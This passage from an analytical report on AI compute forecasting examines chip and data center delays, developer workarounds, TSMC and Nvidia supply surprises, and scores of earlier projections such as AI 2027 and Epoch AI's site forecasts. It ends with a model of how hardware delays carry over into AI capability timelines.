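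The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1x to 50x. Most of the uncertainty comes from the effect of compute, since two LLaMA generations imply gains of 4x and 5x a year while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x. The central figure rises to 9x if the comparison follows the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. Epoch AI's older estimate, used for the 8.6-month limit, is 3x. The method also assumes that algorithms help small and large models equally, which Ho and colleagues had too little data to test.

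A forecast of effective compute that assumes a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms already includes that gain, so the gain does not by itself make up for a delay. If training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 6x, effective compute grows 24x a year. If training compute stayed flat for a year, algorithms would have to improve 24x that year for effective compute to match the forecast.

There is no good reason to assume that algorithms will improve faster because hardware is late. A shortage might make developers work harder on efficiency, and Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But a shortage also leaves developers less compute for experiments.

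### A one-year delay, worked through

Suppose a developer plans to quadruple its chips every year from the end of 2026, while keeping the length of its training runs and the share of its chips used for training constant. Its largest run uses 10 percent of its chips for seven and a half months. But all the chips due in 2027 arrive a year late.

The developer raises the share of its chips used for the run to 25 percent, which multiplies training compute by 2.5, and lengthens the run to 8.6 months, which multiplies it by 1.15. Together, these changes multiply it by about 2.9. The table sets training compute and the number of chips to 1 at the end of 2026 and doesn't account for the time between installing chips and finishing a model.

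| End of year | Planned training compute | Chips | Training compute with workarounds | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2027 | 4 | 1 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 2028, if deliveries resume | 16 | 4 | 11.5 | 3 |
| 2028, if chips slip another year | 16 | 1 | 2.9 | 15 |

In 2027, reallocating chips and lengthening training runs make up for nine months of the twelve-month delay. This mainly reduces the compute available for experiments. If half the chips serve users throughout, the share used for experiments falls from 40 to 25 percent. With a smaller share of a stock that has not grown, experiments get 84 percent less compute than planned.

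If hardware deliveries resume in 2028, training compute grows 4x again and stays three months behind, but only while the developer keeps 25 percent of its chips in the run and maintains the longer duration. If it goes back to its earlier chip share and run length, training compute grows 1.4x that year and ends up twelve months behind. If the chips slip by another year, the developer has nothing left to reallocate, so training compute doesn't grow and the lag increases from three months to fifteen.

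### How workarounds can hide a slowdown

One objection to these allowances is that they hide a slowdown and make it more abrupt when it appears. Suppose growth in a developer's chips gradually falls from 4x to 2x, and the developer uses the same 2.9x reserve to keep training compute on its old trend for as long as possible.

| Year | Growth in chips | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5x | 4x |
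| 2 | 3x | 4x |
| 3 | 2.5x | 4x |
| 4 | 2x | 2.4x |
| 5 | 2x | 2x |

The slowdown in training compute is not visible for the first three years, and then most of it appears in a single year. Extending the 4x annual trend would give a forecast of 1,024 times the original training compute after five years. The actual figure would be about 300 times, compared with about 105 times without workarounds.

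The objection is right about the warning signs, but workarounds still belong in the projection. They raise training compute in every year of this example, and they can bridge a temporary delay until the late chips arrive. Progress can also continue after workarounds run out. Epoch AI points out that even with flat spending, the world's stock of chips would keep growing for years and chips would keep improving.

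Forecasters should count a workaround as a one-time increase in training compute, not as part of the long-run growth factor. In a forecast to 2030, a reserve of 2.9x should multiply the level of training compute once, and growth after that should follow the developer's supply of chips. Forecasters should also track how long training runs last and how much of its compute a developer devotes to them. If both are rising while chip deliveries slow, training compute is growing at a rate that the hardware can't sustain.

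## Accounting for supply that grew faster than forecast, 2023 to 2025

Once a developer has used up its workarounds, it depends on the supply of chips. From 2023 to 2025, that supply repeatedly grew faster than companies and analysts had forecast, even though many projects were late. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, although Sightline Climate counted about a quarter of the data center capacity planned for that year as late.

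### Nvidia's forecast of May 2023

On 24 May 2023, NVIDIA (2023) reported revenue of $7.19 billion for the quarter to April and forecast $11 billion for the next. The forecast was over 50 percent higher than analysts expected (Gordon, 2023, *Nvidia surges past $900B market value after forecast surprise*), so analysts had expected roughly no growth. NVIDIA went on to report revenue of $22.1 billion for the quarter to January 2024 and $26.0 billion for the quarter to April 2024. Its quarterly data center revenue rose from $4.28 billion to $22.6 billion in the year to April 2024, according to the company.

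Epoch AI found that Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then grew about 70 percent a year. In effect, the jump moved the sales curve to an earlier date. A forecaster who fits a trend through the jump will overestimate later growth. For example, sales that quadruple in one year and then grow 1.7x a year for two years rise 11.6x in total, an average of about 2.3x a year. Three more years at that average would multiply sales by another 11.6, compared with 4.9 at 1.7x a year.

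### TSMC's forecasts

In July 2023 TSMC said that AI made up 6 percent of its revenue. According to Counterpoint Research, the company expected AI revenue to grow nearly 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2027 and to reach a share in the low teens by 2027. The share reached the mid-teens in 2024, three years early. TrendForce reports that AI accelerator revenue tripled that year, whereas steady growth of 50 percent would have multiplied it by 1.5. AI accelerator revenue was therefore twice the forecast level, or about 20 months ahead of the forecast.

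Wei's forecast that TSMC's accelerator revenue would double in 2025 was too high. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he put the accelerators' share of 2025 revenue in the high teens. If the share rose from 15 to 18 percent while total revenue grew 35.9 percent, accelerator revenue grew about 1.6x. Even a rise from 14 to 19 percent would mean only 1.8x. AI revenue was still almost two years ahead of the 2023 forecast, but most of that lead came from the jump in 2024.

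| Quantity | Forecast made in | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of TSMC revenue | July 2023 | low teens in 2027 | mid-teens in 2024 |
| Growth in AI accelerator revenue, 2025 | early 2025 | 2x | about 1.6x |
| Growth in TSMC revenue, 2025 | early 2025 | mid-20s percent | 35.9 percent |
| Growth in TSMC revenue, 2026 | January 2026 | close to 30 percent | about 44 percent (October forecast) |

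TSMC raised its forecast of total revenue twice during 2025, as Bloomberg's *TSMC Raises Outlook in Vote of Confidence for AI ‘Megatrend’* (2025) reported in October. Revenue for the year was about 9 percent above the first forecast. The October 2026 forecast, which 张 reports, is about 11 percent above January's.

TSMC also raised its long-range forecast. It had expected AI accelerator revenue to grow more than 40 percent a year for five years from 2024, which means at least a fivefold increase. In January 2026 it raised the rate to the mid-to-high fifties, or roughly a ninefold increase by 2029. In July Wei told investors that growth would be "stronger than what we said before" but gave no new number.

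Packaging capacity followed a similar course. In July 2023 TSMC planned to double its capacity for CoWoS, its main method of packaging AI chips, by the end of 2024. It later planned for growth of more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, about a 19-fold increase. In mid-2026 Mizuho Securities raised its estimate of capacity for that year from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of 200,000 or more for 2027. These figures are plans and outside estimates, so they are weaker evidence than TSMC's reported revenue.

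### Spending by the cloud companies

The largest buyers also spent more than they had planned. Meta began 2024 with a capital budget of $30 billion to $37 billion and spent about $39 billion. Alphabet began 2025 planning to spend $75 billion and spent about $91 billion. For 2026, analysts' average estimate of AI capital spending by the major cloud companies rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

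AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, raised her estimate of the 2027 market for data center AI chips from $150 billion in June 2023 to $400 billion that December. Her revision shows how quickly expectations changed, but it is poor evidence about supply because AMD sells these chips and a forecast for 2027 can't be checked yet.

### Separating dollars, chips and running compute

These revenue and spending figures are in dollars, so higher prices alone can raise them. In July 2023 an analyst asked how much of TSMC's 50 percent AI growth would come from volume and how much from price. Wei answered, "We cannot separate out" (from Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*).

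Nvidia's May 2023 forecast can be used to estimate roughly how much of its revenue growth came from higher volume. The company expected revenue to grow 53 percent and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to rise from 64.6 to 68.6 percent. Together, these figures imply that the cost of making its products would grow only 36 percent, from $2.54 billion to about $3.45 billion. If the cost per product stayed the same, volume also grew by about 36 percent, and higher prices and a shift toward more profitable products added a further 13 percent (1.36 × 1.13 = 1.53). On that assumption, most of the unexpected growth was a real increase in supply.

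Wafer counts don't depend on prices. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports that TSMC projects demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold over four years, or 1.8x a year. But this measures demand rather than supply, and a wafer of newer chips provides more computing power than a wafer of older ones.

Higher prices probably account for more of the spending revisions for 2026. When TSMC raised its capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, Wei named rising demand as the main reason and more expensive tools as the second. Memory prices have risen too. If equipment costs 20 percent more than analysts assumed in January, a 50 percent larger budget buys only 25 percent more equipment.

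Growth in capital spending can also understate growth in compute. The cloud companies' capital spending in 2025 was about 1.7 times the 2024 amount, while Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute was 2.7 times the 2024 amount. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and companies may have spent a larger share of their budgets on AI.

Extra chips also take time to install. With a lag of one or two quarters, unexpectedly high sales in December would increase the stock of chips in operation between March and June, or later if the buildings were not ready.

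### Where the extra supply came from

At first, much of the extra supply came from existing capacity. Nvidia's inventories fell by about $550 million in the quarter before its surprise forecast, and Huang said the company had ordered substantially more chips for the second half of 2023. The only shortage was in packaging. TSMC had spare wafer capacity because demand for almost everything except AI was weak, and it expected its total revenue to fall 10 percent that year.

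TSMC's capital spending supports this account. It was about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024, so AI accelerator revenue tripled without an increase in total investment. Spending then rose to $40.9 billion in 2025, with $60 billion or more planned for 2026.

Packaging could also expand faster than wafer production. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen, while a new chip plant takes years to reach full output. TSMC could therefore respond to a surge in orders within about a year. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that outside packaging companies expanded as well.

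By 2026 TSMC had to work harder to find capacity, so it converted machines from its 5-nanometer process to the newer 3-nanometer process, shared work among plants of different generations and brought forward the opening of its second Arizona plant. 张 quotes Wei as saying that TSMC was also building more 3-nanometer plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, a break from its long-standing practice of adding no more capacity for a process once it has reached its target.

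High prices gave suppliers the money and the motive to expand. TSMC's gross margin rose from 59.9 percent in 2025 to 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and its CEO, C.C. Wei, mentioned a memory company with a margin of 86 percent. Buyers' commitments also helped. Cloud companies asked TSMC directly for capacity, and Anthropic's payment for gas generators let a supplier complete an order it could not afford on its own.

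### How much capacity is left to convert

Converting other production to AI chips adds proportionally less as AI's share of production grows. When AI was 6 percent of TSMC's revenue, moving a tenth of the remaining business to AI would have made AI output about 2.6 times as large. At 18 percent, the same move would make it about 1.5 times as large, and at 40 percent, only 1.15 times. This calculation treats revenue as a measure of capacity and doesn't account for TSMC's oldest plants being unable to make AI chips, so the real gains would be smaller.

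AI accelerators also compete with other AI hardware for wafers. In July 2026 Wei said that AI agents were increasing demand for ordinary processors, which use the same advanced processes, and that TSMC was working with customers to balance supply between processors and accelerators. Smartphones still brought in 21 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, but Apple, which Chen describes as one of TSMC's two dominant customers for advanced chips, is unlikely to give up much capacity.

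Suppliers reported shortages at nearly every stage in 2026. Besides packaging, Wei mentioned shortages of chip-testing machines and of the simple chips that manage power in data centers. When an analyst suggested that demand for the most advanced chips exceeded supply by 30 to 50 percent, Wei would only call the gap "very big". According to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies said memory makers had gained unprecedented pricing power because supply was short and only three companies remained. New customers for GE Vernova's gas turbines must wait until 2031 for delivery.

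However, a shortage means only that buyers want more than suppliers can make, and supply can still meet its forecast. Packaging was short in 2023 and in 2026, and capacity beat expectations in between. Shortages do make it harder to increase production at short notice, because an increase at one stage is useless unless the other stages can match it.

Supply will still grow quickly. TSMC has about 20 plants under construction and expects its 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027. But these plans are already public, so a forecast that includes them can be too low only if TSMC exceeds them. Until 2028, the extra supply would have to come mainly from packaging, higher output per plant and further conversion. Another surprise as large as the one in 2023 and 2024 is therefore unlikely, although one of about 10 percent would be normal.

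### Whether buyers can keep paying

The cloud companies financed most of the expansion from their own earnings, which no longer cover it. According to Epoch AI, the capital spending of the five largest has grown about 70 percent a year since mid-2023, while cash from their operations has grown about 23 percent a year. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending overtook cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, one quarter earlier than Epoch AI had projected.

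According to Epoch AI's trends, Oracle had already crossed that line and Amazon was crossing it in mid-2026. Alphabet would cross it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

If both growth rates continued after the crossing, the five companies would need outside money for 28 percent of their capital spending after one year and 48 percent after two. They have begun to raise it. Alphabet sold about $85 billion of shares in June 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). S&P Global Ratings does not treat the crossing as a limit. In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), it expects the six largest cloud companies to spend more than they earn in cash in both 2026 and 2027.

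Once spending exceeds cash flow, its growth depends on investors' confidence. If investors stopped providing money, spending could grow only as fast as cash flow. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so purchases of computing power would grow about 1.6x a year (1.23 × 1.3) instead of 2.2x (1.7 × 1.3). Correcting a projection for construction delays would not account for this slowdown.

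### Which forecasts to discount for delay

A data center developer can attract customers and investors by announcing an early completion date. The chip supplier TSMC has to pay for a plant whether or not customers fill it, so it builds less capacity than they request. Forecasters should therefore allow for delays in announced data center projects, but not automatically in TSMC's plans.

A trend fitted to delivered capacity needs no such discount, as an invented example shows. Developers announce 2.5 times as much new capacity each year as the year before. At first they deliver 60 percent of it on time and the rest a year late, but from year 3 they deliver only 40 percent on time.

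| Year | Announced for that year | Share on time | Delivered that year | Trend from years 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60% | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 60% | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 40% | 35 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 156 | 40% | 100 | 119 |
| 5 | 391 | 40% | 250 | 297 |

In the first two years, deliveries are 24 percent below the announced amount but still grow 2.5x. A projection based on the amount announced for year 2 should be reduced by 24 percent, but one that extends the trend in deliveries should not, because that trend already includes the shortfall. Subtracting another 24 percent would give 14.4 instead of the 19 delivered.

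When delays get worse in year 3, deliveries fall 26 percent below the trend. The gap then narrows to 16 percent, because more late projects arrive from the previous year, and growth returns to 2.5x. The lasting rise in lateness leaves deliveries a little over two months behind the trend.

A trend based on deliveries also includes unexpected past gains in supply, such as Nvidia's jump if it covers 2023 and TSMC's use of spare capacity if it covers 2024. Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5x a year starts in 2024, so it excludes Nvidia's jump but still includes some of TSMC's gain. A forecaster who expects converting spare capacity to add less in future should lower the growth factor and keep this adjustment separate from any allowance for delay.

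## Scoring earlier compute projections against what was built

Compute forecasts turn out too high when construction runs late and too low when more supply arrives than expected. Comparing old forecasts with what companies built shows which error was larger. By late 2026, forecasts of total world compute had mostly been about right or too low, even though most of the named sites that can be checked had opened late.

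### Five ways of handling delay

The most common method is to extend a past trend and then check whether anything would stop it. Epoch AI did this in 2024 for training compute, and Aschenbrenner did it for the largest cluster, with a less thorough check. The method can rule out impossible growth, but it tends to miss delays that slow a trend without stopping it. The limits used in the check also depend on supply forecasts that may be out of date.

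Edelman and Ho instead add lead time as projects grow, which misses companies that start the next project before the last one is finished.

Epoch AI's data center database, SynMax and SemiAnalysis track sites one by one. Only this method shows which stage of a project is late. Its totals become too low for dates further in the future, and its estimates for the sites it does cover can be too optimistic if they rely on the builders' own projections.

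A forecaster can also let growth taper after a set year. Dean expected growth in chip production to fall from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x after 2027, when wafers for AI chips would start to run short. The year is hard to choose. Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before then, but TSMC was calling wafers the main bottleneck in early 2026.

The last method is a scenario with fixed dates, such as *AI 2027*. Fixed dates are easy to score, but a single scenario gives no range for how late each step might be, and a delay to one step can make every later date wrong.

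### Aschenbrenner's one-gigawatt cluster

Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of a 1 GW cluster in 2026, costing tens of billions of dollars, was correct for the largest site. By late November 2026 both Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had more than 1 GW for computing equipment. Epoch AI put the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion in August, when it had 946 MW.

However, he was forecasting a training cluster, and SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor share Colossus 2. Nobody has shown that a single training run used the whole site.

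The date on which a projection counts as met also depends on which source a forecaster accepts. On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI estimated 239 MW of computing equipment for that month.

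One correct date is weak support for leaving delays out of a projection. Aschenbrenner's next step is 10 GW in 2028, but the largest site in Epoch AI's September data for the first half of that year had less than 2.3 GW.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* can be compared with outside estimates at two dates. The September forecasts in the table assume steady growth between his year-end figures.

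| Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 16 million running |
| World stock, early September 2026 | 31 million | 32 million running |
| OpenAI's stock, end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
| xAI's stock, end of 2025 | 1.5 million | 0.6 million |
| World AI power, early September 2026 | 23 GW | 39 GW |

The September 2026 estimates come from Epoch AI's database. The sites listed in it held 13.9 million H100-equivalents, according to Globaia, and Epoch AI estimated that they made up 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

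Dean counted chips produced, so the 20 million sold is the fairer comparison for 2025. That is about 12 percent above his forecast, or nearly two months ahead of it. He started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024 and expected the stock to grow 2.1x in 2025. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the stock has grown 3.3x a year since 2022 (90 percent interval 2.7x to 4.1x), which implies only about 6 million at the end of 2024. His starting level was too high and his growth factor too low, and the two errors partly canceled out. If growth stays well above 2.25x a year, his forecast of 100 million for December 2027 will be too low, even though the first checks look good.

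The forecast for xAI was more than twice the actual figure, while the forecast for OpenAI was close. As with SynMax's list of sites, the total was much easier to predict than the individual figures that made it up.

Dean underestimated power use, expecting each H100-equivalent to need about 700 watts in 2026, including cooling. The sites in Epoch AI's database used about 950 watts for computing equipment alone, or about 1,240 with cooling and other overhead. The 39 GW in the table is based on the assumption that the rest of the world's chips are as efficient as those at these sites. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an earlier count, but it gives only a minimum of 10 GW, so it can't show whether the gap is real. If it is, late power connections will delay more of Dean's projected chips than his power figures suggest.

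*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found in February that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Compute was "mostly on pace", with the largest training run as a possible exception. Counting each prediction equally raises the average to 75 percent. This gives much more weight to compute, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, so the increase suggests that compute did better than the other categories.

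By the summer the AI Futures Project had raised its overall estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, but it had dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 from the calculation, so the new figure is a poor guide to hardware delays. Nothing in the table supports applying a pace of 80 percent to Dean's world stock, which would cut its growth from 2.25x to 1.9x a year.

The largest known training run, Grok 4, used about half the compute that AI 2027 projected. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) quotes the scenario's claim that the leading company's public model of late 2025 had used 10²⁷ FLOP. At growth of 4x a year, a run half that size is six months behind, and if no company has trained anything larger since, the lag is now well over a year. The AI Futures Project stresses that companies disclose so little that a larger run is hard to rule out. Developers chose to use their compute for other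 things. Late hardware is an unlikely cause, since OpenAI had slightly more compute than Dean's growth rate implied.

### Epoch AI's 2024 limits

Epoch AI's 2024 study projected that the power available to AI in the United States would grow 47 percent a year, from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030. At that rate, it would reach about 9 GW in late 2026. By then, the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks had 15.7 GW for computing equipment and 20.4 GW in total. Even if a third of this capacity were outside the United States, the rest would exceed the forecast, before counting any American sites missing from the database.

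The study's central growth rate, which Epoch AI called arguably conservative, was too low. It implied that all US data centers would add 7 or 8 GW in 2026, whereas SemiAnalysis expects 21 GW. Many projects were late during this period, but the larger error was underestimating how many projects companies would start.

The forecast for single sites has held up so far. Epoch AI thought campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030, and two sites had passed 1 GW by November 2026.

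The study's central estimate for chips was that one training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The 32 million running in September 2026 are spread across every company and use, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could gather 10 to 40 percent of the supply, so a run of that size would require a world stock of 250 million to 1 billion. To reach that by the end of 2030, the stock would have to grow 1.6x to 2.2x a year. It has recently grown faster than that, so the central estimate is still plausible and may be too low.

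### Five sites that were due to pass one gigawatt

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it gave the month when each of five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI estimated that facility power is about 1.3 times the power for computing equipment, and the last column uses that ratio.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Computing equipment, November 2026 | Facility power |
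|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.3 GW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.6 GW |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026 | below 676 MW | below 0.9 GW |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.9 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.1 GW |

Three of the five data centers had passed 1 GW by November, probably all of them late. New Carlisle seems to have done so in March, when its computing capacity rose by almost half. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW between 6 April and 15 June, one to four months late. Abilene needed its eighth building to get there, and Epoch AI had moved that building's expected date from July to November.

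The other two would be at least six and eight months late, but they may simply be smaller than Epoch AI thought. It had called Fayetteville "borderline" from the start. Epoch AI warns that true cooling capacity can range from half to twice its model's estimate, depending on fan speed, although its estimates have been within a factor of 1.5 wherever it could check them. Prometheus could therefore already be above 1 GW.

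Trackers also disagree with each other. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

Early phases seem easier to date than later ones. In one announcement, Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in March 2026 and the full site by September 2027. The first phase was running by mid-April. By September 2026, the date for the site's largest listed capacity had moved to May 2028, eight months later than the original date for the full site.

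### Successive forecasts for Colossus 2

In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected 1.1 million by July. This looks like a cut of a fifth, but the first figure was for an unspecified date in 2026 and the second for a particular stage. Epoch AI's log shows the stages:

| Date | H100-equivalents | What had been added |
|---|---|---|
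| October 2025 | 278,000 | about 110,000 GB200 processors |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | about 110,000 GB300 processors |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | at least 220,000 more GB300 processors |
| February 2027 (forecast in August) | 1,824,000 | Building 3 |

By late November the site had reached 1.475 million, meeting the original forecast about a month early. The increase since June is about half the amount Epoch AI expected from Building 3, which suggests that part of the building opened early.

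The site was therefore late for its 1 GW milestone but on time for its year-end capacity. A forecaster would have been correct to record a delay when scoring the first milestone in March 2026, or a success when scoring the second in December.

### Successive forecasts for Hyperion

Forecasts for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana have moved much further.

| Forecast made | Expected date | What was expected |
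|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | late 2029 or 2030 | more than 1.5 GW |
| November 2025 | January 2028 | first phase |
| June 2026 | January 2028 | 3.7 million H100-equivalents |
| September 2026 | January 2028 | 4.25 million |
| November 2026 | end of 2028 | 2.84 million |
| November 2026 | end of 2029 | 5.24 million |

The first two rows describe different phases, so the change of about two years between them was not a gain. But at the ratio of chips to power in the September data, the 3.7 million H100-equivalents in the June forecast would need almost 1.5 GW, so Epoch AI was by then expecting roughly the amount in the first row about two years sooner. A record of dates alone would not show this change, because it would list "January 2028" three times.

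The November revision removed this gain. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now ties the site's opening to gas turbines. The utility Entergy Louisiana expects two plants next to the campus, totaling 1,508 MW, to be running by the end of 2028 and a third plant nearby in 2029. Epoch AI expects all nine buildings to be operating when the first two plants are. On this schedule, Hyperion would pass 1.5 GW in 2029, close to the oldest forecast.

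Satellite images from September 2026 show three finished buildings with nearly all their cooling installed, but they could stand idle for up to two years for lack of power unless Meta finds another source. A partial opening could come earlier, but the entry gives no date for one.

It is too soon to call this a delay by Meta, because January 2028 has not arrived. Epoch AI changed its evidence, from a Meta blog post to a utility's schedule for its turbines. Estimates of the site's final size have barely moved. Epoch AI's early and very rough figure of 5.1 million H100-equivalents is within 3 percent of the present one. *Hyperion (data center)* gives a possible 5 GW, but that is Meta's longer-term ambition for the site.

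The revision also weakens the recovery in the largest-site record that Epoch AI's September data showed. Without Hyperion, the largest site in January 2028 would be Cedar Rapids, at 3.67 million, if it opens on time. The record would then be three to four months behind the June trend line instead of two.

### How much these scores can show

There are too few scores to rank the five methods. If each of the five gigawatt sites independently had a 50 percent chance of being on time, there would be a 19 percent chance that at most one was, so the result is compatible with quite good forecasting. The sites also share suppliers and fall in the same year, so they provide less evidence than five independent tests would.

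Nearly all the scored forecasts cover 2024 to 2026, when spending on AI grew faster than almost anyone expected. This growth favored forecasters who made no deduction for delay. The scores are a weak test of tapering or added lead time, which would change a forecast mainly after 2027. Most of the outcomes are also Epoch AI's own estimates, so an error in its methods could affect both a forecast and its score.

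On this evidence, a forecaster can reasonably leave a projection of the world total for the next year uncorrected, while allowing several months of delay for a named site's next large phase.

### A record worth keeping

These forecasts are hard to score mostly because nobody wrote down the necessary details. A useful record has one entry for each phase of each site, as in these two examples.

| | Colossus 2 | Hyperion |
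|---|---|---|
| Forecast made | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| Quantity | 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 3.7 million H100-equivalents |
| Phase | not stated | not stated |
| Due | during 2026 | 1 January 2028 |
| Main evidence | satellite images and permits | Meta blog post |
| Stage likely to finish last | not stated | not stated |
| Latest estimate | 1.475 million in November 2026 | 2.84 million by the end of 2028 |
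| Score | met | open |

Each entry also needs a range, such as the dates by which the forecaster thinks the phase has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of opening. After 20 or 30 phases, the forecaster can check whether about half opened by their 50 percent dates. A phase that is six months overdue and still hasn't opened should count as "at least six months late", because leaving it out would understate the average delay.

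Forecasters need to keep old versions of tracker data, because trackers revise their estimates of current capacity as well as their projections. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* logs these changes automatically. On 6 November 2026 it recorded that the projected computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site had fallen from 168,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, while projected power had risen slightly. The drop in capacity came with a new estimate of the chips inside, so it would be wrong to treat it as a construction delay.

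Grading rules should also be set before the result is known. The State of AI Report publishes its rules and its full record of 69 graded forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists in advance what evidence would change each of its verdicts. Four of the eight predictions it examines were still open or too early to grade after two years, so a compute forecast for 2030 should include some milestones due within months.

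## Carrying a hardware delay into forecasts of AI capability

People usually consult a compute forecast to learn when AI will be able to do something, such as finish a month-long software project or replace a researcher. If compute arrives a year late, these capabilities may arrive less than a year late, because developers can keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. How far algorithms can improve without new hardware is disputed. Depending on the answer, a one-year delay in compute delays a capability by between about four months and a full year.

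### The effective-compute formula

If training compute grows by a factor *g* each year and algorithms improve by a factor *a*, effective compute, which combines the two, grows by *g* × *a*. Suppose that compute stops growing for *d* years and then resumes its old growth, while algorithms improve on schedule. Effective compute falls below its trend by a factor of *g*ᵈ, and every level it reaches after the pause is late by

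capability delay = *d* × ln *g* / (ln *g* + ln *a*)

If compute grows 2.6x a year and algorithms improve 5x a year, a one-year pause in compute growth delays AI capability by 0.96 / (0.96 + 1.61) = 0.37 years, or about four and a half months.

| Growth in compute | Improvement in algorithms | Delay from a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6x | 5x | 4.5 months |
| 4x | 6x | 5.2 months |
| 4x | 3x | 6.7 months |
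| 5x | 3x | 7.1 months |

The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain input. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1x to 50x a year. If compute grows 4x a year, that range would put the capability delay anywhere from three months to a year.

A capability due during the pause is delayed less, because compute has not yet fallen a full year behind. At the growth rates in the first row, a capability due six months into the pause arrives about three and a half months late, and one due three months in arrives less than two months late.

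The formula assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on the missing hardware. If algorithmic progress stops whenever compute stops growing, effective compute stops growing too, and capability is delayed by the full year.

### Time horizons that grow in proportion to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which the full delay applies. The model forecasts the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50 percent success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

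The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon *Y* depend on effective compute, where *A* is the gain from algorithms and *C* is training compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The second describes how fast algorithms improve, given the compute *E* that a developer spends on experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Because β is positive, new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. A developer that runs the same number of experiments every year therefore makes smaller and smaller percentage gains. To keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, it has to keep increasing its experiments, and in the long run the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of 4x a year is 2x.)

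If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute, *A* and *C* both grow in proportion to it. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Within the model, this can happen only if a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

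Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by 0.454 percent, so ten times the compute lengthens it 2.8-fold. They also infer that algorithms improved about 3.5x a year. With compute growing 4x a year, these figures reproduce the seven-month doubling time. If compute grew only 2x a year, the doubling time would rise to 14 months in their model, or to about nine and a half months if algorithms kept improving 3.5x a year regardless.

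### What the Llama and Qwen models can test

Whitfill and colleagues checked the first equation using two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families.

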